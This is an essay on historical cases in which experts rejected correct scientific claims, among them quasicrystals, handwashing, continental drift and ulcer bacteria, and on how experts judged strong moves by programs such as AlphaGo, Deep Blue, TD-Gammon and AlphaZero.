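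In 1929 Russell published the first comprehensive table of the Sun's composition, based on his own analysis of its spectrum. It listed far more hydrogen than any other element. He acknowledged Payne's work only briefly. By then other astronomers had reached the same conclusion from other features of the Sun's light, so the result no longer depended on Payne's calculation. The mistaken rejection, which Payne had published under her own name, had lasted four years.

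### A symmetry that crystals could not have

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same when rotated by a tenth of a full turn, which was impossible for a crystal according to the textbooks of the time.

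The textbook proof relied on defining a crystal as an arrangement that repeats at regular intervals. Suppose two equivalent points, A and B, are a distance 1 apart, and no two equivalent points are closer together. If the arrangement looks the same after a turn through an angle θ, then turning B about A through θ, and A about B through θ the other way, must give two more equivalent points. The distance between these new points is |1 − 2 cos θ|, which cannot lie between 0 and 1 because no two equivalent points are closer together than A and B.

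| Symmetry | Angle θ | Distance between the new points | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 180° | 3 | Yes |
| Three-fold | 120° | 2 | Yes |
| Four-fold | 90° | 1 | Yes |
| Five-fold | 72° | 0.38 | No |
| Six-fold | 60° | 0 (the points coincide) | Yes |
| Ten-fold | 36° | 0.62 | No |

The proof is correct, but it applies only to arrangements that repeat. Sharp spots show that the atoms have long-range order, and crystallographers had assumed that such order requires repetition. In the 1970s Roger Penrose had found tilings that are highly ordered but never repeat. The crystallographer Alan Mackay had calculated that such a tiling would scatter light into a ten-fold pattern, as *Quasicrystals* (2013) notes. Few experimenters knew of this work.

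Many of Shechtman's colleagues opposed him, some ridiculed him, and referees rejected his first paper. He published in 1984 with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn. According to *Gateways towards quasicrystals* (2011), they reported sharp peaks with icosahedral symmetry, the symmetry of a twenty-sided die, which has six five-fold axes.

Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes and a founder of modern structural chemistry, became the most prominent critic. He thought the alloy consisted of twins, ordinary crystals that have grown together at fixed angles. Several cubic crystals arranged around a common axis can imitate five-fold symmetry. A careful crystallographer would suspect twinning first, and Shechtman had done so himself. In 1982 he had checked for it by forming images of the alloy from single diffraction spots. In such images, some pieces of a twinned crystal should appear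 bright and others dark, but he found no twins.

Pauling's model needed a repeating unit of at least a thousand atoms, according to *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase* (2015). A cube holding a thousand metal atoms has edges of roughly 25 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and produces peaks corresponding to spacings of 25/√N ångströms, for most whole numbers N. For N = 157 and N = 158, the spacings are 1.995 and 1.989 ångströms, which differ by only 0.3 per cent. With spacings this close together, one will nearly match almost any measurement, so Pauling's success in matching the measured peak positions was weak evidence that he was right.

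*Nature* printed four replies to Pauling in 1986. A later experiment used nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes the surroundings of individual atoms, to compare the alloy with a related ordinary crystal. It gave strong evidence that the alloy was not made of large twinned cubes. Many crystallographers still distrusted electron diffraction and wanted X-ray measurements, but the grains in Shechtman's alloy were too small to X-ray individually. By 1987 groups in France and Japan had grown larger samples of these materials, now called quasicrystals, and X-rays showed the same forbidden symmetry. Most of the remaining sceptics then accepted the result. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as a solid with an essentially sharp diffraction pattern, which removed the requirement that its structure repeat.

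Pauling was still proposing twinned structures in 1989, as the papers cited in *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* (2015) show. He once suggested to Shechtman that they write a paper together, but he died in 1994 without accepting quasicrystals. A few physicists have since tried to defend a version in which the twinning occurs on a much smaller scale. *Quasicrystal structure prediction* (2023), a review of the field, calls Pauling's models incorrect. His doubts were sensible in 1985, when nobody could say where the atoms were, but by the end of the decade he was replacing one failed model with another.

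### Chlorine and childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first and midwives in the second. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, was the main cause of death in both. Between 1841 and 1846 about 10 per cent of women died in the first clinic and about 4 per cent in the second.

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor at the hospital, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the autopsy room to the women they examined. Midwives did no autopsies. In mid-May he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

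Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's death rates from his records.

| Period | First clinic | Deaths / women | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | No chlorine | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | No chlorine, few autopsies | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | No chlorine, autopsies resume | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
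| May 1847 | Chlorine from mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of chlorine washing, the death rate was 1.3 per cent in both clinics. The earlier fall, in the winter of 1846–47, came before the washing began but is consistent with Semmelweis's theory. Another assistant, Breit, held his post for those months, and Breit and his students seldom did autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, came back.

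Instead of this table, his critics had a report that his friend Ferdinand von Hebra published at the end of 1847, which gave a death rate of 3.04 per cent over seven months of washing. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) argues that these early figures did Semmelweis more harm than good. In his records, the rate for the first five months of 1847 was only 5.6 per cent, probably because someone had written 912 births for February instead of 312. The correct rate would be 7.8 per cent.

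Johann Klein, the head of the clinic, thought that the improvement was natural variation, and Professor Levy in Copenhagen agreed. If the deaths had been independent, chance would have produced a drop from 5.6 to 3.04 per cent in this many women less than one time in ten thousand. But deaths from an infectious disease come in clusters. In 1841 the clinic's monthly rate had ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent, and the rate had recently stayed low for five months without any chlorine. Klein's objection was therefore fair at the start of 1848. The figures for 1848 were enough to answer it, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861.

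Levy also argued that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill anyone. This reasoning is sound for a poison, whose effect depends on the dose, but not for bacteria, which multiply in the body. At the time, nobody had good evidence that bacteria caused disease. Most European doctors blamed bad air or the weather and season, and Semmelweis was asking them to give up these theories without offering a worked-out replacement.

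Sceptics could have raised a better objection than either of these. When deaths mounted, the first clinic moved sick women to other wards, and their deaths did not count in its figures, so its death rate might have fallen only because it moved more of them. Stang and colleagues calculated that the clinic would have had to transfer about 360 more dying women in 1848 to hide a death rate as high as that of 1846, which is eight times the number of deaths it recorded in 1848. Semmelweis reported that these transfers stopped once handwashing began, so the earlier figures understated the deaths and the real improvement was larger than the figures showed.

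Semmelweis changed his hypothesis during the trial. In October 1847 the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus and then, without washing again, examined other patients, many of whom died. He concluded that decaying matter from living patients, not just from corpses, was dangerous, and ordered washing between examinations. According to the article *Ignaz Semmelweis*, his friends left out this change when they publicized his work. A doctor who had seen childbed fever in a town where nobody dissected corpses could therefore dismiss the whole idea.

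Semmelweis's experiments on animals were inconclusive. Seven of the nine rabbits he infected developed similar damage, but he broke off the series, and a second one gave ambiguous results. His 1861 book was long and repetitive, and in it he insulted his opponents and wrongly insisted that decaying matter explained every case of childbed fever.

Klein and his colleagues had another motive to reject the result, since accepting it meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women. Lynøe and colleagues report that many clinicians who rejected the theory still adopted handwashing. Semmelweis's successors in Vienna kept it up half-heartedly, and in 1854 the first clinic's death rate reached 9.1 per cent. The dispute over the theory ended only after Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus from the blood of a woman with childbed fever, some thirty years after the trial.

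### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. *Wegener's thinking about the mechanism* (Jacoby, 2015) dates the idea to 1910, when new data on the Atlantic sea floor appeared.

The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and the edges of their continental shelves fit even better. Rock formations and mountain belts that stop at one coast resume on the other, which Wegener compared to lines of print running across a torn newspaper. Mesosaurus, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, left fossils only in southern Africa and eastern South America. Traces of an ice age about 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the globe, some in hot deserts. When Wegener and the climatologist Wladimir Köppen plotted these traces on a map of the reunited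 continents, the traces clustered around the South Pole, as NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes.

Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener made the strong objection that continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans and floats on it, so a land bridge could no more sink than an iceberg could.

Wegener's own theory ran into trouble over what moved the continents. He imagined them pushing through the ocean floor like ships through ice, and he suggested two forces that might drive them. One was the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. The other, which he called the pole-fleeing force, comes from the Earth's rotation and pushes floating continents towards the equator. According to Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics*, scientists quickly rejected both after calculating how weak they were.

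The pole-fleeing force exists, but at its strongest it is only about two millionths of a continent's weight. A continent 5,000 kilometres wide would press on the sea floor in front of it with about three times atmospheric pressure, and solid rock can withstand at least a thousand times that. The tidal force is weaker still. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys pointed out that tides strong enough to move continents would also stop the Earth's rotation within a few years. Wegener could answer that even a tiny force will move a body through a fluid if it acts for long enough. Jeffreys replied that the sea floor is a solid, which does not yield below a certain stress, and that a continent forced through it would break up.

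Wegener's estimate of the speed was also badly wrong. Expeditions had measured the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and the results suggested that it had moved away from Europe by 420 metres in the first interval (9 metres a year) and 1,190 metres in the second (32 metres a year). But the observers had worked out their longitude from the position of the Moon. At that latitude an error of two arcseconds, about a thousandth of the Moon's width, shifts the calculated position by about 450 metres, more than the movement in the first interval. The real rate is about two centimetres a year. At that rate an ocean 3,000 kilometres wide takes 150 million years to open, which agrees much better with the fossils than the 100,000 years it would take at 30 metres a year.

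Many critics attacked Wegener's way of working as well as his physics. In a passage collected in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, the palaeontologist Edward Berry accused him of a "state of auto-intoxication" in which an idea comes to seem a fact. Harry Fielding Reid complained in 1922 that Wegener had guessed at a cause and then deduced the evidence. These criticisms had some basis. The geology blog Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) notes that he chose his examples selectively and had no formal training in geology. His being an outsider did not weaken the fossil evidence, but leading geologists gave it great weight, according to the US Geological Survey.

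Wegener knew that he had no adequate mechanism, and wrote that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better candidate, in which heat from radioactivity keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating and this flow carries the continents along. Wegener mentioned the idea in the 1929 edition of his book, a year before he died, but few others took it up.

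The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. In 1962 Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms along ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards on both sides. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records its direction as it cools. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that a spreading floor should therefore carry magnetic stripes that are symmetrical about the ridge. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected it, and a referee for one of them thought it more suitable for a cocktail party.

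By 1966 ships had recorded magnetic stripes that matched closely on either side of a ridge. The stripes also showed how fast the sea floor moves. Earth's magnetic field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, and south of Iceland the boundary from that time lies about eight kilometres from the middle of the ridge. The floor there has moved about one centimetre a year on each side, so the two sides separate at about two centimetres a year. This evidence did not depend on coastlines or fossils, and most geologists accepted drift within a few years.

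It also showed that Jeffreys had been right to say continents do not plough through the sea floor. They ride on large plates that include it. Geologists accepted the movement long before they agreed on which forces drive the plates, so the lack of an agreed mechanism need not have stopped them from accepting it in the 1920s.

### Was the ulcer theory resisted for too long?

The most popular recent example of experts rejecting a correct claim concerns stomach ulcers. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in a sample from an inflamed stomach. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. In 1984 they suggested that bacteria cause ulcers. *Publish or perish*, an essay on scientific publishing, gives the usual version of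 what followed, in which "Nobody believed them" and Marshall proved everyone wrong by drinking a culture of the bacteria and falling ill. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The story that experts dismissed Barry Marshall's claim that bacteria cause ulcers is partly true. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that the Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. Many gastroenterologists called his idea preposterous. Good Morning America reported that Walter Peterson, one of the doubters, remembered Marshall as "a zealot" who called his opponents the "Acid Mafia".

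Microbiologists quickly accepted that the bacteria lived in the stomach, and several began to study them. The claim that the bacteria cause ulcers was harder to accept, because an association in one study of 100 patients might only mean that they thrive in damaged tissue. Most infected people also never get an ulcer. Marshall's self-experiment did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers either. Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth* says in its headline that he gave himself an ulcer, but he developed only gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which cleared up on its own.

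The doubters also had a theory that had led to an effective treatment. Kimball Atwood, a physician who had called the story of Marshall's ostracism a myth in 2004, points out on the blog Science-Based Medicine that drugs against stomach acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back once patients stopped taking the drugs.

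Earlier bacterial theories had given doctors further reason for caution. In the early twentieth century Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the sources of infection, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in 1,180 people and found none, using a stain that does not show them. Many accounts say that the idea of a bacterial cause survived until his study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the literature of the preceding decade for *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) and found that researchers had largely dropped the idea before Palmer published. His mistake therefore did much less damage than the usual account suggests.

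A series of trials, which Thagard describes, changed doctors' minds. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues reported on 100 patients with both an ulcer and the infection. Within a year ulcers had returned in 84 per cent of those who were still infected and 21 per cent of those who were not. Critics objected that the treatment contained bismuth, which might heal ulcers in some other way. They also objected that bismuth darkens the stools, so patients could tell what they were taking. In 1993 an Austrian team answered them with a trial of antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in about 85 per cent of patients who received only an acid blocker, and in very few of those who also received antibiotics. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

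The recommendation came ten years after the hypothesis, but only six years after the first good trial and about one year after the trial that dealt with the bismuth. That is not slow for a treatment that requires several drugs with side effects. Warren later said the profession's caution was probably good for most patients. The gastroenterologists who said Marshall had not yet shown the hypothesis to be true were correct, but those who called it preposterous in 1983 were mistaken, because nothing they knew ruled it out.

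### When was doubt reasonable?

Much of the criticism in these disputes was accurate. The forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, Semmelweis was wrong to insist on a single cause, and Marshall and Warren had only a correlation in 1984. Critics went wrong when they treated flaws in the argument for a claim as strong evidence that the claim was false.

A made-up example shows how little a failed mechanism should count against a theory. Suppose a geologist in 1920 thinks continental drift is as likely as not. Every proposed mechanism will fail if the continents do not move, but the first will probably fail even if they do, say seven times in ten, because people seldom guess the cause of a new phenomenon first time. Learning that Wegener's forces are too weak should then lower the geologist's probability of drift from 50 per cent to 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent. A proof that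 no force could move a continent would justify a much larger drop, but Jeffreys had shown this only for continents that plough through the sea floor.

Whether to act on a claim also depends on more than how likely it is to be true. Chlorine solution was cheap, so an obstetrician who thought Semmelweis was probably wrong still had good reason to wash his hands in it. A doctor who withheld antibiotics from an ulcer patient in 1984 had a stronger case than an obstetrician who didn't wash, because acid blockers were safer than antibiotics and relieved the symptoms.

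Doubters who turned down a test are the hardest to defend. In 1848 the Vienna medical faculty agreed to set up a commission to examine Semmelweis's results. Klein protested because he had been left out, and the ministry stopped the commission before it began.

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, met a similar refusal. From 1958 he treated ulcers with his own mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. He never saw or grew the bacteria, and when regulators asked which germ he was fighting, he could not settle on one. His notes do not record how each patient fared. An American journal rejected his paper in 1966, and Atwood admits that without hindsight it would be hard to tell him from a quack. But in 1967 Lykoudis proposed that a state hospital treat 100 patients, 50 with his mixture and 50 in the usual way. He wrote that he could understand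 why the authorities would not approve his drug, but not "their refusal to test it". They refused again, and the following year a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. If his mixture worked nearly as well as the drugs in the Austrian trial, 50 patients in each group would have been enough to show that it worked.

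## Have experts misjudged strong moves by game-playing programs?

A player who thinks an opponent's move is bad still has to play on, and the rest of the game usually provides some evidence of whether the move was good. This differs from the case of John Lykoudis's ulcer mixture, which the Greek authorities could refuse to test.

Chess, Go and checkers involve no luck, and both players see the whole board, so every position has a definite outcome if both sides play perfectly. A move is a mistake if it makes that outcome worse for the player, whatever anyone thinks of it. Outside the small endgames that computers have solved, people have to judge moves by a stronger program's estimate or by the results of many games.

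Experts have both underrated and overrated programs' moves. In the most famous case, from Go, most experts only called a brilliant move strange, although people often say that experts rejected it. In chess, a world champion resigned too early because he overestimated a machine.

### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth.

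Players call this a shoulder hit. It pushes the opponent's stones along the edge while the attacker gains strength towards the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, it lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory, which most players considered too much to give up.

Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator who called AlphaGo's move "an original move" while he checked his screens for a mistake. The web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* credits the American professional Michael Redmond with the better-known remark "I thought it was a mistake", but the commentators seem to have been wondering whether someone had relayed the move wrongly. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said, "It's not a human move." Lee took more than ten minutes to reply to it.

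None of this amounts to calling the move bad. The closest to a rejection is a second-hand report in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the game. Gu Li and other Chinese professionals apparently laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it as the work of a middling professional. The person who reported this did not know which move they meant.

Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from a part of AlphaGo that DeepMind had trained to predict strong players' moves, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good. More than 300 points on the board were still empty, and many of them must also have had tiny probabilities because a stone there would have achieved nothing.

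AlphaGo's win doesn't show that the move was strong, because Lee could have lost through a later mistake. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides a better test by analyzing the game with KataGo, a stronger program from a different developer. KataGo would have made one more exchange first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that the move was strong, but not proof, because KataGo has weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 games out of 15, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program against it.

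### Lee's answer in game four

In the fourth game, Lee surprised everyone on move 78 by wedging a white stone between black stones in the centre, where AlphaGo had built up a large area. Gu Li called the move the "hand of God". AlphaGo replied badly, but for several more moves it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, before the estimate collapsed. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 78, too, at about 1 in 10,000.

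Professionals and stronger programs later found replies that would have kept Black ahead. When Lee retired in 2019, he told the news agency Yonhap that he owed the win to a bug in the program.

The commentators were therefore wrong if they meant that move 78 won by force. But if Lee was already losing, move 78 wasn't a mistake, because every other move would also have lost against perfect play. The best he could do was set a problem that AlphaGo was likely to get wrong.

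By the fifth game, people were reluctant to call any of AlphaGo's moves a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) mentions an early move that looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new ...". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had written during the game that the program had made a bad mistake by missing a well-known sequence.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

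Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against IBM's computer Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He won the first. In the second, Deep Blue had White and gradually restricted his pieces. At move 36 it could have won two pawns with its queen, as Kasparov expected a computer to do. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to e4, blocking Black's best chance of counterplay. Kasparov saw that the moves were strong, but he did not believe that a machine would play like this and wrongly hinted that a human had helped it.

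IBM published Deep Blue's logs in 2000. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) compared some of them with a modern program's choices and with notes by the grandmaster John Nunn. Program evaluations are in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's verdict | Komodo 8's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, 10...h6 | "Worse than useless" | Playable, with an even position |
| Game 1, 22...g4 | Weakens the king's side but gains some activity | Costs about 0.76 of a pawn |
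| Game 1, 33...Qb5 | "A serious error" | Turns an equal position into +0.69 |
| Game 2, 26.f4 | "A stunning move" | Prefers 26.Bd1 |

Komodo's evaluation clearly supports Nunn's judgment only on 33...Qb5. He was too hard on 10...h6, and he thought Black was strategically lost before 22...g4, when Komodo rates the position as roughly equal. One of Silver's readers points out that the best programs' evaluations often differ by about 0.4, so small gaps mean little.

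The move 26.f4 stunned Nunn, but Deep Blue's log makes it look less human than it did at the time. White had been pressing on one side of the board, and this pawn move opened a second front on the other. The log, which Silver prints, shows that Deep Blue's preference switched to 26.Bd1, a quiet bishop move, and then back to 26.f4, although Silver writes that it never considered anything else. When time ran out, its evaluations of the two moves were 0.03 of a pawn apart. If the search had stopped a little earlier, Deep Blue would have played 26.Bd1.

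Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, rook to a6. In the computer's log, the predicted reply was a queen exchange that would leave White about 1.6 pawns ahead. Kasparov could instead have moved his queen to e3 and given up a bishop, aiming for perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game.

Several people worked on this idea through the night. One of them recalls in *Deep Blue*, a thread on a computer chess forum, that they used every computer they had, and that until then "even the best player on the planet thought it was lost". The Independent explained that the defence depends on a pawn move to h5, which lets the black queen give check on g4 many moves later. During the third game, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced on stage that they had given the machine the position and that, after several minutes, it had also evaluated the position as a draw.

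Kasparov had apparently assumed that Deep Blue would not have allowed a draw. A move from the first game may have encouraged him to think so. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue made a rook move that looked pointless, and Kasparov's team decided it must have calculated extremely far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later said that a bug had made it choose a move at random.

Newer programs have made the draw less certain. Given the queen move, Komodo 8 lowers its evaluation from more than +2 to +0.40 within a few seconds, and Silver concludes that the move would have saved the game. But one of his readers reports that a deeper search finds a way out of the checks, leaving White a pawn up in an ending with queens and rooks. In another forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, users argued over a pawn ending that could arise later. One user's program showed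 White seven pawns ahead, while another user's three programs showed complete equality.

Kasparov was wrong to resign, since White had no easy win, but nobody has proved that he could have drawn. The position still had 20 pieces, far too many for an exhaustive database to cover.

### Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, who dominated checkers for forty years and lost only a handful of games, was right to trust his own judgement over a machine's. In 1990 he played 14 games against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta. Schaeffer recalled that in one game, as soon as he had played Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that."

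Chinook was searching about 20 half-moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one, and it evaluated its own position as better. Over the next few moves the advantage disappeared, and then Tinsley was ahead. Chinook's team resigned on move 36. Schaeffer later worked out that the program would have needed to search about 60 half-moves ahead to find that its tenth move lost.

Tinsley won that game and the other 13 were draws, so he was still the slightly stronger player. When a weaker player makes a move that looks wrong to a stronger one, it usually is wrong. A Go professional watching AlphaGo in 2016 could not assume this about its moves, because AlphaGo was probably the better player.

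### How to open a game of backgammon

Backgammon is played with dice, so a player who makes the better move often still loses. Experts measure a move by its equity, the average number of points per game that a player would win or lose after making it.

In backgammon, each player races 15 checkers around the board, and can hit an opposing checker that stands alone and send it back to the start. For most of the game's history, players have disagreed about how to play the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. They can *slot*, which leaves one checker exposed on the five-point, a valuable blocking point. The opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, but otherwise the player can usually secure the point next turn. Or they can *split*, which separates the two checkers furthest from home and risks much less.

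Backgammon players preferred to split for at least 150 years, according to *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006). In the 1960s and 1970s many chess players took up the game and brought in a more ambitious style, in which they slotted. They won so much that by the end of the 1970s one could attend a whole tournament without seeing a split.

TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move it shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The program chose to split rather than slot. In 1992 Bill Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out each option thousands of times with different dice and averaged the results, and splitting came out ahead. A few leading players tried it and did well. *Temporal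 Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the slot soon virtually disappeared from tournaments.

TD-Gammon also differed from the experts on how to play a double four rolled by Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, in the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Sylvester made the obvious play, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different play, and its rollout put that play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted this result, although the program had tested its own choice.

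The same problem affected the opening rolls. When an opponent hits the slotted checker, the player often ends up in a back game, holding points deep in the opponent's territory and waiting for a late chance to hit. The early programs played back games badly. In the same month as Tesauro's article, Woolsey (1995) warned in *Opening Rolls* that such a program might underrate the slot, and some top players kept slotting for this reason.

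They were partly right. Robertie writes that as programs got better at back games, the slot became the best play for 2-1. It was still wrong for 4-1, and for 5-1 it was almost as good as the split. Players who had given up the slot for all three rolls because of computer analysis had overcorrected.

The differences are tiny. When Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, rolled out the positions with a later program, GNU Backgammon, the slot was better by 0.0043 points a game for 2-1, and the split was better by 0.0087 for 4-1. The result of a single game typically varies by about 1.4 points, so a player would have to try each option about 200,000 times before a difference of 0.0087 stood out from luck, and only one game in fifteen opens with a 4-1. The experts of the 1970s could not have learned from experience which play was better, so their mistake was being so sure.

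### Two bishops against a knight

A computer can solve a chess ending with few pieces by working backwards. It lists every possible position and marks those in which Black is checkmated or White has captured the last piece that could save Black. Next it marks every position from which White can move to a marked one, and every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked one. It repeats this step until it finds no more positions to mark. White can force a win from the marked positions and no others.

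In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, did this for five-piece endings, including king and two bishops against king and knight. Players had long considered that ending a draw. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position in which Black's king and knight seem safe near a corner, and nobody had found how to break this defence. As late as 1981 the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed a position of this kind as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to the chess program Stockfish.

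Thompson's database covered about 121 million positions and showed that the bishops generally win. White needs 45 moves to win from the position Speelman had doubted, and the longest wins take 66. White first has to force Black out of the corner, which takes several moves, and then stop Black from setting up the same defence in another corner.

The old verdict was more reasonable in practice than in theory, because the rules allowed a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a defender who could hold out that long was safe. The Spectator's *Brace of bishops* gives some evidence against the verdict, though from only one game. Its columnist had this ending in 1975 and won the knight in 25 moves without knowing the correct plan.

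Experts had believed something false for more than a century, but they did not reject the correction. By 1991 FIDE, the world chess federation, was allowing 75 moves for this ending, though it later went back to 50. Nobody could check 121 million positions by hand, just as mathematicians could not check the four colour proof by hand. But a doubter could choose any defence and see whether the database beat it.

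### Can grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to humans and teach them to four grandmasters.

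They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and compared it with worse lines that the search had also explored. AlphaZero's neural network turns every position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

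v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's list for a position in the chosen line, z⁻ is its list for the matching position in a worse line, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A list v that satisfies these conditions measures something that the chosen line has more of, so it may represent an idea behind the choice. For ideas that consist of avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

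Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that did badly on positions illustrating a concept, and tested whether it improved after training on similar positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

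An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

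| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The improvement from 25 to 47 per cent is still probably real. If we treat each puzzle as a separate trial, luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty.

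It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. When training the early version of AlphaZero, the researchers also trained a copy on random positions for comparison, but they did nothing similar with the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player might have learned only to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with top players, who already look for unusual moves.

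In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence around Black's king. In one variation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is not. The grandmaster had not found the idea, but called it "clever" after seeing the analysis.

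The 2023 version of the paper adds that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. If AlphaZero was right, some of the best players in the world rejected correct moves just after studying similar examples.

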